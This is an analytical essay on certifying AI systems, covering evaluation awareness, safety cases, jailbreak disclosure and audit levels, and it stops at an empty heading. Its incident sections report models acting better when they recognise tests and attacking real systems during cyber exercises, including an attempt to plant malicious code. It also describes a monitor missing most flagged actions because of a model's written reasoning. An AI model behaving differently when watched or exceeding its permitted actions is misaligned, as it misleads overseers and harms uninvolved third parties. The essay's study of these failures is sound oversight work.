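Volkswagen's engineers programmed their software to cheat on emissions tests, but a language model can learn to behave better in tests through training, without anyone writing such a rule. The developer may not know about the difference, so a misleading pass is not by itself a sign of fraud. An inspector with Volkswagen's code could have found the rule, whereas a model's weights contain no equivalent line to look for. A model also detects tests less reliably than Volkswagen's software did, and may detect one test but miss the next.

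The effect on a test result is easy to calculate if one knows how often the model recognises the test. Let *q* be the share of test runs in which it does, *a* its failure rate in those runs, and *u* its failure rate in the rest:

> failure rate in tests = q × a + (1 − q) × u

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test and misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 90% of test runs, testers will measure a failure rate of 1%, while users could see 10%. Recognition also weakens the evidence from tests with no failures. By the 3/n rule, 300 runs without a failure put an upper limit of about 1% on the failure rate. If the model recognised 270 of those runs, only the other 30 show how it behaves in use, and the limit rises to about 10%.

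In practice, nobody knows *q*. Testers can count the runs in which a model's written reasoning mentions a test, but the model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic described the model's evaluation awareness as "significant, and not always verbalized". For an earlier model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic's researchers found signs of awareness in the model's internal activity in about 29% of test transcripts, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a digest of the company's findings. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its own assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

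Recognising that a situation is artificial can also make a model behave worse. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish evaluation awareness from simulation awareness, in which a model treats its surroundings as fake and may therefore do things it would avoid in reality. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took the final harmful step in 32% of their simulated exercises, but in 89% of runs it also wrote, correctly, that the results of its actions were fabricated. It could take that step less often in a real exercise.

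But testers shouldn't dismiss bad behaviour for this reason. Mythos 5 also wrote that its targets were simulated when it was attacking real ones. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that nothing is real. Good behaviour in a test the model recognises deserves much less weight.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests by measuring its cars' emissions on the road. The nearest equivalent for language models is to test them on tasks from real use. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* reports that three Claude models couldn't reliably distinguish real tasks run through the institute's test set-up from records of actual use, though they could still somewhat recognise scenarios written to test safety. Most real tasks give a model little opportunity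 to do serious harm, so testers who want to see rare, severe failures still have to invent situations that provoke them.

### What Anthropic and the UK institute found in 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In its September review, Anthropic added a fourth incident and withdrew that explanation. It concluded that the models had explained away considerable evidence that the internet was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

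Anthropic considered Mythos 5's conduct the most worrying. Yet in Anthropic's pre-release assessment, the model had behaved about as well as Opus 4.8, slightly worse than Mythos Preview and better than all other earlier Claude models. It had also achieved the best result to date on an outside benchmark for prompt injection. When Anthropic later ran its simulated security exercises with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, the highest rate of the eight models. Opus 4.6, which had ranked below Mythos 5 in the pre-release assessment, did so in 21%.

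Anthropic wrote that its "pre-release auditing did not warn" it about the severity of the problem. Its auditors had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within the rules. The earlier ranking may have been correct for the situations they did try. No attacker was involved, so a pass can mislead when a system meets an untested situation, just as it can when the system meets an untested attack. Anthropic has since added such exercises to its tests. In its assessment of a later model, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

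The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had its own incident in late July. It ran 122 tests on seven models and found unsanctioned actions in ten of the tests, nine of which were among the 43 run on Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately turned on internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its generally available models were off. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried and failed to get malicious code into a real software project whose developers were not involved in the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm.

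Because the safeguards were off, the incidents are better evidence about the models than about most products. Anthropic calculates that the cyber filters on Claude Fable 5, a closely related model, would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. But Mythos 5 ships without those filters, as iTnews reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, so the customers Anthropic trusts with it use a system closer to the tested one than the general public does.

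On 23 October, Anthropic and the institute each published an analysis of the institute's incident. Anthropic replayed the incident and found that newer models started the same attack far less often than Mythos 5. Brinsa reports that the newer models did so in 0 to 13% of replays, compared with 83% for Mythos 5, and that Anthropic doubts evaluation awareness explains the difference.

The institute also found a steep fall across 100 of its own simulated scenarios, but was less sure of the reason. Only 2% of Mythos 5's runs included a suggestion that it might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model keeps to its instructions and limits. Such suggestions were much more common in runs of the newer Anthropic models. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the models had improved or had become better at recognising this kind of test.

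The institute's results look quite different beside those that Anthropic had published in September:

| Model | Took the final harmful step in the institute's simulation | Took any severely harmful action in Anthropic's simulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

Mythos 5 was the worst of these models by a wide margin in both sets of results, so that finding seems solid. The size of the later improvement is much less certain. In Anthropic's simulation, the two newer models misbehaved about two-fifths as often as Mythos 5, while in the institute's they did so at most one-sixtieth as often. Part of the gap arises because Anthropic counted acts such as faking an identity, while the institute counted only attempts to deliver malicious code. Anthropic's automated tester also tried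 to provoke bad behaviour. Still, a certifier could have honestly reported either 33% or 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic released the model without submitting it to the institute.

Anthropic has some evidence that training helped. On a 10-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, Opus 5's average score improved from about 4.4 early in training to 1.7 near the end, and adding more alignment exercises also lowered the score. But these scores also come from simulated tests, and a model that learned during training to recognise such tests might show the same pattern. Both explanations could also be partly right.

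### Certifying a named combination

Brinsa proposes that approval apply to a documented combination of model, permitted actions and protective controls. For the email assistant, the certificate might list version 3 of model X, the vendor's instructions and version 7 of its filter. It would also state that the assistant may read the text of emails and save drafts but may not open attachments or send anything. A buyer could compare the certificate with the product on offer and would easily see that the two no longer matched once the company turned on sending.

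Naming the combination also makes sense because a safeguard that works with one model can fail with another, and separate certificates for the model and the safeguard would not reveal that. Anthropic checked whether one of its monitoring systems would have caught the incidents. The monitor flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during its attack but only about 1% of Mythos 5's, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. When Anthropic hid that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of Mythos 5's actions too. A different filter, which blocks dangerous actions in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, would have stopped 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and 7% of those of an unreleased research model.

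The certificate should list what the system may do, because a list of prohibitions can easily miss something. Brinsa describes an agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, that was assigned to try out example tasks on random web pages. Its instructions banned logging in, making purchases and several other actions, but not submitting forms, and it sent a false tip about a murder to a police website.

Testing every combination of models, tools and settings would be expensive. A vendor that offers three models, four sets of tools and two filter settings has 24 combinations, and an update to one model affects eight of them. An AIUC-1 assessment takes about four to eight weeks, so a vendor that changed its product every month would usually have a new version before the assessors had finished testing the old one. Automated attacks such as FAR.AI's random search cost far less than expert red teams, but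 the vendor would still need people to check the results.

Strict rules could make products less safe. If every change cancels the certificate, a vendor that learns of a new jailbreak has to choose between fixing it right away and staying certified. A certifier could allow urgent fixes and test them afterwards, which seems better than delaying them. But it shouldn't assume that a fix is harmless because it only adds restrictions. In a limited number of replays, Mythos 5 often responded to a blocked action by trying a slightly different one.

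Brinsa suggests a targeted check after a narrow change, and an independent assessment using criteria published in advance after a major increase in autonomy. If the email company changed the assistant's greeting, it could rerun an automated benchmark overnight. If it adopted a new version of the model, it would need to run the full set of jailbreak and prompt injection tests. Giving the assistant permission to send emails would require a new assessment, because the old one depended on a check by the user that would no longer happen. The vendor benefits from calling every change narrow, so the certificate needs to define the categories of change and the rules for reopening an approval before any changes are made.

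Good design can reduce retesting. If ordinary software gives the drafting assistant no way to send email, that limit holds whichever model the company installs, as do the design-level guarantees against prompt injection. A certifier could verify the limit once and recheck it only when the software changes. If the limit is only written in the assistant's instructions, the certifier needs to test it again with every new model.

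A model can recognise a test even when every component matches the product, so naming the combination doesn't solve evaluation awareness. Short tests can also miss behaviour that appears only in longer use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the model's most concerning behaviour emerged only in monitored use inside the company, after a 24-hour review had cleared it for wider internal work. A certifier can at least publish what it knows about whether the model recognised the tests. "No harmful action in 300 runs, in 120 of which the model wrote that it might be in a test" would help a buyer judge how much to trust those runs.

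## Safety cases and approvals that can be withdrawn

Even when a certificate names the exact version, filters and permissions that a laboratory tested, a hospital may still have to work out for itself why 12 harmful responses in 2,000 is good enough. In a safety case, the developer has to make that argument. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Industries including railways, aviation and offshore oil now use them.

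*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. Passing a benchmark provides some of the evidence but little of the other three parts.

The simplest argument in a safety case is that the model lacks the ability to do serious harm. Once a model has that ability, the developer has to argue that its safeguards keep people from using the ability, and new attacks can weaken that argument.

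### A short safety case for misuse safeguards

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents such an argument for an imaginary AI assistant. Without safeguards, the assistant could help a novice (someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000) cause large-scale harm. The table summarizes their case, with detection on a separate line.

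| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Top claim:** expected harm from misuse stays below a set threshold | The five claims below | The failure of a claim that the others can't make up for |
| **Route:** the only serious danger is that the assistant helps novices along one known route to harm | Tests of dangerous abilities, judged by experts | The assistant also helps experts, or helps along another route |
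| **Effort:** getting past the safeguards takes novices so long that few succeed | Timed attacks by a skilled, well-paid red team | An easier attack that the red team missed |
| **Detection:** the developer notices when the safeguards weaken | Continuous red teaming, monitoring and rewards for reported jailbreaks | A jailbreak that its finder keeps secret |
| **Response:** the developer fixes the problem or restricts access within a month | Written procedures | No fix works, and the company won't restrict a profitable product |
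| **Time:** even with no working safeguards, risk would take longer than that to pass the threshold | Simulations | Harm that takes days instead of months |

To support the effort claim, red-teamers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long each person spends evading the safeguards. The developer tests account bans separately. Red-teamers keep their accounts, but each ban they would have received adds to their recorded time.

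Clymer and colleagues then estimate the yearly risk:

> risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

Safeguards lower an attacker's chance of success by using up time. In an invented example, a novice needs answers to 300 requests and can use five a day, so the project takes 60 days without safeguards. If evading the safeguards adds a day per request, the project takes 360 days. If half of novices would persist for 60 days but only one in 20 for 360, the safeguards cut the number who get all 300 answers by 90%.

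A new class of attack invalidates the effort claim. Once someone publishes a universal jailbreak that the red team didn't think of, the extra 300 days shrink towards zero. The last three claims are meant to keep the top claim true anyway. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden, total failure of the safeguards, and in their example the risk took three months to pass the threshold. If a fix takes up to a month, the developer has about two months to notice the problem.

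The three months came from example settings, and Clymer and colleagues call the one-month limit arbitrary. Their simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how often people attempt to cause harm, although a famous jailbreak might well attract more attempts. Critics can dispute these assumptions because they are written down, whereas the hospital that relies on model X's 0.6% makes similar assumptions without knowing it.

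### GovAI's proposals for biological misuse

Two developers could write similar cases and measure attackers' effort in incompatible ways. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a 2026 report from a research organisation that studies AI policy, observes that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them across models. It asks developers to report:

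- results on shared benchmarks, for each category of biological risk, along with how often the safeguards block harmless requests
- how easily people can bypass the safeguards, and how the model performs when they do
- whether the safeguards are adequate for each major way of deploying the model, since one model may come with different safeguards on different platforms
- how they reassess the safeguards when new findings emerge

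SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes one candidate for a shared benchmark. BioTIER scores models both on refusing dangerous biology questions and on answering safe ones. GovAI also wants requirements to tighten as models become more useful for biology. It wants vetted scientists to be able to bypass restrictions that block their work if they accept extra oversight.

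According to GovAI, current evaluations mostly cover safeguards in the model and neglect access controls and monitoring after release. These matter most when a new attack gets past the model. GovAI's report outlines composite "safeguard levels" indicating which kinds of attacker a deployment can withstand. Defining those levels for unknown attacks will be difficult. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) doesn't recommend any combination of safeguards because researchers are still working out how to measure resistance to novel attacks.

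### Who argues against the safety case?

A developer that wants to release a model also writes the case for releasing it. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft was lost over Afghanistan even though it had a safety case. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) recounts that the official review called that safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It was full of errors, missed the main dangers, and was essentially paperwork. The review also concluded that a careful safety case would have saved the aircraft, so both critics and supporters of safety cases can cite the example.

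Critics think safety cases suffer from bias as well as carelessness. People who try to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that this bias is extremely hard, perhaps impossible, to keep out. Reviewers have the same bias, according to *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers. Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* adds that an AI company probably wouldn't stop if it failed to make a good case, so its staff would feel pressure to make a bad one look good. Redwood would prefer companies to publish reports that collect the strongest evidence for and against danger, with comments from outsiders who have no stake in the company.

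One argument is that developers should carry the burden of proof, because AI companies can avoid looking for evidence of danger. If critics had to prove danger, companies could go ahead simply because no one had found that evidence. Redwood agrees that developers should carry the burden but expects them to offer poor arguments. It suggests including the safety case in the risk report, where outsiders can challenge it.

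Hawkins's remedy is to look for challenges after each step of the argument, before anyone builds on it. A challenge may show that a claim is false, as a working universal jailbreak would for the claim that model X's safeguards can't be broken that way. It may also show only that the evidence doesn't support the claim. This would happen if the red team turned out to own shares in the developer, even if nobody had found a jailbreak.

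Habli, Alexander and Hawkins accept that confirmation bias is a credible worry, but reject criticisms that assume companies write safety cases only after development is over. That assumption may be fair for AI. Feakins and colleagues object that most AI safety cases so far are written after training and argue that tests found nothing wrong. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that testing is only one step in the argument. Developers of language models can explain much less about why their designs should resist attack, so their cases depend more on tests that a new attack can make outdated.

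The probabilities are also hard to justify. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined a seven-part fragment of an argument about cyberattacks. If the parts are independent and all must hold, 95% confidence in the whole requires 99.3% confidence in each (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). Clymer and colleagues' full case has eleven claims at its lowest level. With 95% confidence in each, the same calculation gives 57% confidence in the whole.

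Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone can justify figures like 99.3% for judgements about the future. Separate arguments for the same claim would help if they were unlikely to fail together. Estimating confidence can show developers which doubts to investigate first, even if nobody should trust the final number. Barrett and colleagues also want outside "safety-case red-teamers" to look for doubts that the developer missed. They leave open whether any practical method can justify the confidence needed for catastrophic risks.

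### Approvals that expire or reopen

A regulator or certifier that accepts a safety case has to decide how long to rely on it. In *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, every approval has an expiry date and a list of conditions that invalidate it. No approval can last longer than the evidence behind it. A register records which components each piece of evidence depends on, so that a small change doesn't invalidate all the evidence. If evidence depends critically on the model, a minor update to the model triggers a retest, while a major one makes the evidence invalid. The claim it supported then becomes "unresolved", which *R-BED* does not treat as safe.

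A new attack class changes none of the system's components, so an approval has to list it as a separate trigger. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) supports this, naming changed threats among the developments that weaken earlier evidence and should prompt a reassessment. For model X, the conditions might look like this:

| Event | Effect on the approval |
| --- | --- |
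| Six months pass | It expires unless the laboratory repeats the tests |
| The developer changes the model | It doesn't cover the new version until the laboratory has retested it |
| Somebody reports a new attack class | The laboratory tries the attack within a week, and the approval stands in the meantime |
| The attack works, but only on a few minor requests | The developer has 30 days to fix it |
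| The attack is a universal jailbreak for dangerous requests | The laboratory suspends the approval until a fix passes a retest |

The conditions also need to specify who has to prove what. Under DO-330, an aviation standard for software tools, a relevant change ends an approval unless the applicant shows that the approval still holds, according to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026). But AI approvals usually stay valid until somebody objects.

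Customers and auditors may not know that a trigger has occurred. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a study of bias in language models that companies run on their own servers, found that no provider's contract guaranteed a stable model or advance notice of changes. One model's pattern of bias changed within a year while its name stayed the same. In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, Tang (2026) proposes that developers publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each deployed version so that outsiders could confirm which version the testers examined. Fingerprints would reveal a changed model, but someone would still have to report new attacks.

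Suspending an approval for every jailbreak would be too strict. In June 2026, after a report of a limited bypass, the US government issued an order that led Anthropic to shut off Claude Fable 5. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but every safeguard in use has some weakness, so suspending approvals for any jailbreak would leave hardly any in force.

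Anthropic has since published a draft scale, from 0 to 4, for how serious a cyber jailbreak is. The scale adds up scores for how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily attackers can find it. Assessors may raise the result but not lower it. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. This jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but it scores 0 today because every scanner detects it.

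A certifier could use such a scale to decide whether to set a deadline or suspend approval. The draft covers only cyberattacks, though, and a developer grading jailbreaks of its own model has a reason to grade them low.

### From discovery to public notice

Software companies have an established routine for handling flaws that outsiders find. Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) in the United States has taken reports, worked with the affected companies on fixes and published advisories afterwards. Under the EU's Common Criteria scheme, a company that learns of a possible flaw in a certified product must also analyse its impact and report to the certification body, which can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

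Jailbreaks of language models are handled in a much less orderly way, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (August 2026). The table draws mainly on their account.

| Step | Usual practice for software flaws | Practice for jailbreaks in August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside discovery | Many companies permit good-faith testing | Testing for harmful answers breaks developers' usage rules |
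| Private report | To the company or CERT/CC | Only OpenAI and Anthropic offer specific channels |
| Confirmation | A common severity scale | Developers grade reports themselves, often by unpublished rules |
| Patch | The company issues an update | The developer retrains a filter or the model, on its own schedule |
| Retest | The finder or a certifier can check the fix | Government institutes sometimes do, but there is no general rule |
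| Public notice | An advisory, after a limited delay | Confidentiality agreements may forbid it even after a fix |

Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI in October 2025, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of chemical weapon instructions, and received only an automated reply. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (xAI's later name) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google says this is because fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, since some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples.

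OpenAI and Anthropic require people who report jailbreaks for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons to join a programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers "even resolved" jailbreaks unless the company consents to disclosure. It is unclear whether a researcher may warn a second company that the same jailbreak works on its model. If such warnings aren't allowed, a customer of the second company could hold a valid certificate for a product that the first company's security team knows how to break.

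The authors have a stake because Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for developers and governments, and some of the complaints come from their own experience. But the contract terms they quote are the companies' own, and they acknowledge progress, such as Anthropic's newer channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can use the channel without signing a confidentiality agreement, though Anthropic doesn't pay for reports. Researchers may tell other affected companies, and may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

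Rewards led people to spend thousands of hours attacking Anthropic's classifiers. Clymer and colleagues would also have the developer buy jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price falls to what a novice might pay. Confidentiality requirements make rewards less attractive. When OpenAI offered a reward for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, many commenters on the forum Hacker News objected to the confidentiality agreement. A researcher who refuses to sign can stay silent, publish the jailbreak while it still works, or sell it.

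Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to publish their grading rules, keep reporting channels open all year, and let researchers describe their findings in general terms once the problem is fixed or a set period has passed. In the longer term, they want an independent clearing house, modelled on CERT/CC, to grade reports and notify every affected company at once. In July 2026, university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports into CERT/CC's existing process, but it depends on AI companies choosing to respond. Brundage and colleagues add that researchers who follow agreed rules for testing and disclosure need protection from lawsuits and account bans.

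The clearing house would also publish how long each fix takes. For now, public evidence on speed is limited to a handful of cases. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, during which CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards, according to Anthropic. Unusually, the suspension came before the investigation. Investigating first might have shown that weaker models could do the same work and led to a milder response, but it would also have left the model available in the meantime if the danger had been real.

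### What the reporting laws add

Reporting laws mostly apply after something has gone badly wrong. Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include those that lead to death, serious damage to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure. The Code of Practice gives signatories two days to make a first report about disrupted infrastructure and ten days for a death.

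California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if lives are in imminent danger. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, deaths or injuries that follow the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control, and some cases where a model deceives its developer. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour limit for reporting.

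Without these laws, a company might keep such an incident quiet. But they generally don't cover a working jailbreak that nobody has yet used to cause harm. Rules for ordinary software are broader. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product, even if the attacks haven't killed anyone or shut anything down. None of the AI laws requires a developer to tell its certifier about a new jailbreak, so a certifier that wants to know has to make reporting a condition of the certificate.

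### Can fast repair replace resistance?

If no model can resist every attack, a developer might argue that it's enough to fix each jailbreak quickly. That works only if:

> time to notice + time to fix < time an attacker needs to cause harm

If a weapons project would take a novice many months, a developer that notices a jailbreak in two weeks and fixes it in another week could interrupt the work early. But the attacker keeps any answers already received, and a jailbreak used sparingly may go unnoticed for much longer. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for Fable 5 partly so that it can study jailbreaks after they occur.

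Suppose a new universal jailbreak appears six times a year and each works for ten days. The model is then open to attack for about 60 days a year. An attacker who needs 60 days of help would have to spread the project over roughly a year and might give up, but one who needs only an afternoon can wait for the next jailbreak. Fixing each jailbreak in five days would halve the time the model is open to attack, as would making the model hard enough to break that new jailbreaks appeared half as often.

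When one successful attack can cause irreversible harm, even a fix made within a day may come too late. Clymer and colleagues say that developers probably couldn't respond in time to threats that develop quickly, and leave the problem to future work. An attack that shuts down a hospital's computers could be over within hours, and so could one on an agent that sends money or deletes records. *R-BED* sorts an agent's actions by how easily people can reverse them, and requires human approval for actions that are harder to reverse than a chosen level. Protection against the worst actions has to be in place before the attack, either as resistance in the model or as a limit in the surrounding software.

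Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can recall their copies to fix them. If a certifier withdraws its approval, a hospital may stop using the model, but an attacker won't. A safety case for releasing the weights therefore has to rest on the argument that the model couldn't cause serious harm even without safeguards, since developers can't rely on detecting attacks and responding to them. A new jailbreak doesn't weaken that argument, which already assumes that attackers have removed the safeguards. But the argument fails if somebody later finds a way to draw out abilities that the testers missed.

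## Who checks the evidence and who can rely on the result

According to the sceptic's fourth premise, people learn nothing useful from a certificate that doesn't cover new attacks. That depends on who is relying on the certificate and for what. Suppose a laboratory publishes a finding that in June 2026, two experienced testers with ordinary user accounts attacked version 3 of model X for 40 hours and found no universal jailbreak.

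| Who relies on it | What they have to decide | How the finding can help | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A hospital | Which of two models to install | The same testers broke the other model in ten minutes | The hospital assumes that the model's medical advice is sound |
| An insurer | What premium to charge | Amateurs will probably cause few claims | The insurer overlooks an attack that could hit every customer at once |
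| A court | Whether the developer took reasonable care | It records what the developer had done by June | The developer learned of a working jailbreak in August and did nothing |
| A regulator | Whether the developer ran the tests it promised | It is direct evidence that somebody ran one | The regulator stops asking questions |
| The public | Whether to accept the model's wide release | Somebody outside the company has looked | People conclude that nobody can misuse the model |

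Courts are the clearest example of someone who can still rely on a safety certification after attackers invent new methods. In a negligence case, judges ask what a careful developer would have done with the knowledge available at the time. If somebody invents a new class of jailbreak in September, it hardly matters that a test in June left it out, because nobody could have included it. But passing the test isn't a complete defence. In the 1932 *T.J. Hooper* case, a US appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tug companies didn't supply them. A developer that ran only the customary tests could also be held liable if a better safeguard was cheap and available.

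The premise comes closest to being true for the public. Someone who fears a biological attack can't reduce their risk by switching to a safer chatbot. Also, 40 hours of work by two testers provides little evidence of what the most capable attackers could do.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

All five readers also need to know how much the laboratory relied on what the developer told it. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe this. At higher levels, auditors get more access and accept fewer of the developer's claims without checking them.

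| Level | Time and access | What the auditor might conclude | What the auditor could still miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months. Queries to several versions of the system, with filters on or off, and some internal documents. | Three weeks of tests produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. | Abilities that are hard to draw out; systems the company didn't mention; any deliberate concealment |
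| AAL-2, moderate | Months. Partial access to the model's internals, samples of training logs, full safety cases and staff interviews. | The company's own test results can be reproduced, and it followed its rules for this release. | Problems in systems the auditor didn't sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years. Full access to every model, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine any decision. | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion; compromised hardware |
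| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Tamper-evident records, checks on the chips, and unannounced inspections by several teams. | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it is trying hard to cheat. | Entirely new ways of evading the checks; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all leading models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the frontier. They describe AAL-1 as the highest level reached in practice as of January 2026, and count a review of one of Anthropic's risk reports by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, among the first examples. In some other industries, such a short engagement wouldn't be called an audit. They estimate, with much uncertainty, that AAL-1 costs $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 about $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year.

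The top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, aren't feasible yet because an auditor would have to prove that nothing is missing. To rule out a secret training run, the auditor needs an account of how the company used all its computing power, backed by records that the company can't forge. AAL-4 adds checks that the chips are genuine, including destroying a sample of them to look for tampering. Auditors would also need secure facilities that let them test a model without taking its secrets or being watched by the company. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested software for this, but only on small systems that no customers use. Some obstacles are organisational. For example, someone other than the audited company must pay for an AAL-3 audit. Brundage and colleagues guessed that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

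An assurance level measures confidence in the auditor's conclusion. An AAL-3 audit could establish with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor, so a buyer can't infer high safety from high assurance.

A higher level on the scale also protects readers more from a dishonest company than from an inventive attacker. Full access would help an auditor find weaknesses that an outsider would miss, and an auditor who watches continuously would hear of a new jailbreak sooner. But Brundage and colleagues say an AAL-3 audit can't rule out unknown weaknesses in the best current alignment techniques.

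(The paper's many authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, organisations that assess AI systems or insure them and would gain from more auditing. Not every author endorses every claim.)

### Who pays, who chooses and who gets access

An auditor with good access may still go easy on a client. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. AI auditing has even fewer large clients. If six developers bought most of the audits, an auditor that offended one could lose about a sixth of the market.

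A company that chooses its assessor can also hire several and publish only the best result. Suppose each of five laboratories has a 20% chance of wrongly passing a weak model, and their mistakes are independent. A company that hires one laboratory has a 20% chance of an undeserved pass. If it hires all five, the chance of at least one is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that prevent this practice, along with disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies.

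Developers also control evaluations, less visibly, by deciding who gets access. Most outside evaluators see only what ordinary users see. Those with more access usually work under confidential contracts, and the developer can influence when they test, what they cover and what they publish. Evaluators who want to be given access again have a reason not to complain.

OpenAI published its own terms for outside assessors on 22 September 2026. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants assessors to examine its safety cases, including whether staff followed the conditions in them, and to test whether its safeguards withstand jailbreaks. OpenAI would give assessors partial access to how the system works and involve them earlier in development. It wants them to "reach their own conclusions". This role is broader than the one in OpenAI's *Strengthening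 our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which defined such assessments as evaluations meant "to confirm or provide additional evidence to claims" about safety, though it also mentioned blind spots.

Under the 2026 terms, developers would get time to fix problems before assessors publish, and could ask for redactions. Both are justified, because assessors should not publish a working jailbreak while the product is still vulnerable to it. But if assessors describe only the repaired product, buyers won't learn that it failed at first, or how badly. A report could give the results from before and after the repair and mark where the developer requested redactions. Brundage and colleagues suggest that boards and, in some cases, regulators receive the unredacted version.

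OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what an assessment should disclose: the system tested, its tools, the methods used to draw out its abilities, the resources available and the checks on the results. An outsider could use those details to distinguish a 40-hour attack by experts from an afternoon of testing on a public benchmark.

Compulsory audits don't solve the problem if companies can decide whether the rules apply to them. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil-liberties group, points to a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, and employers had considerable discretion over whether their tools were covered. When Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024), they found audit reports from only 18.

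### The Mythos 5.1 dispute

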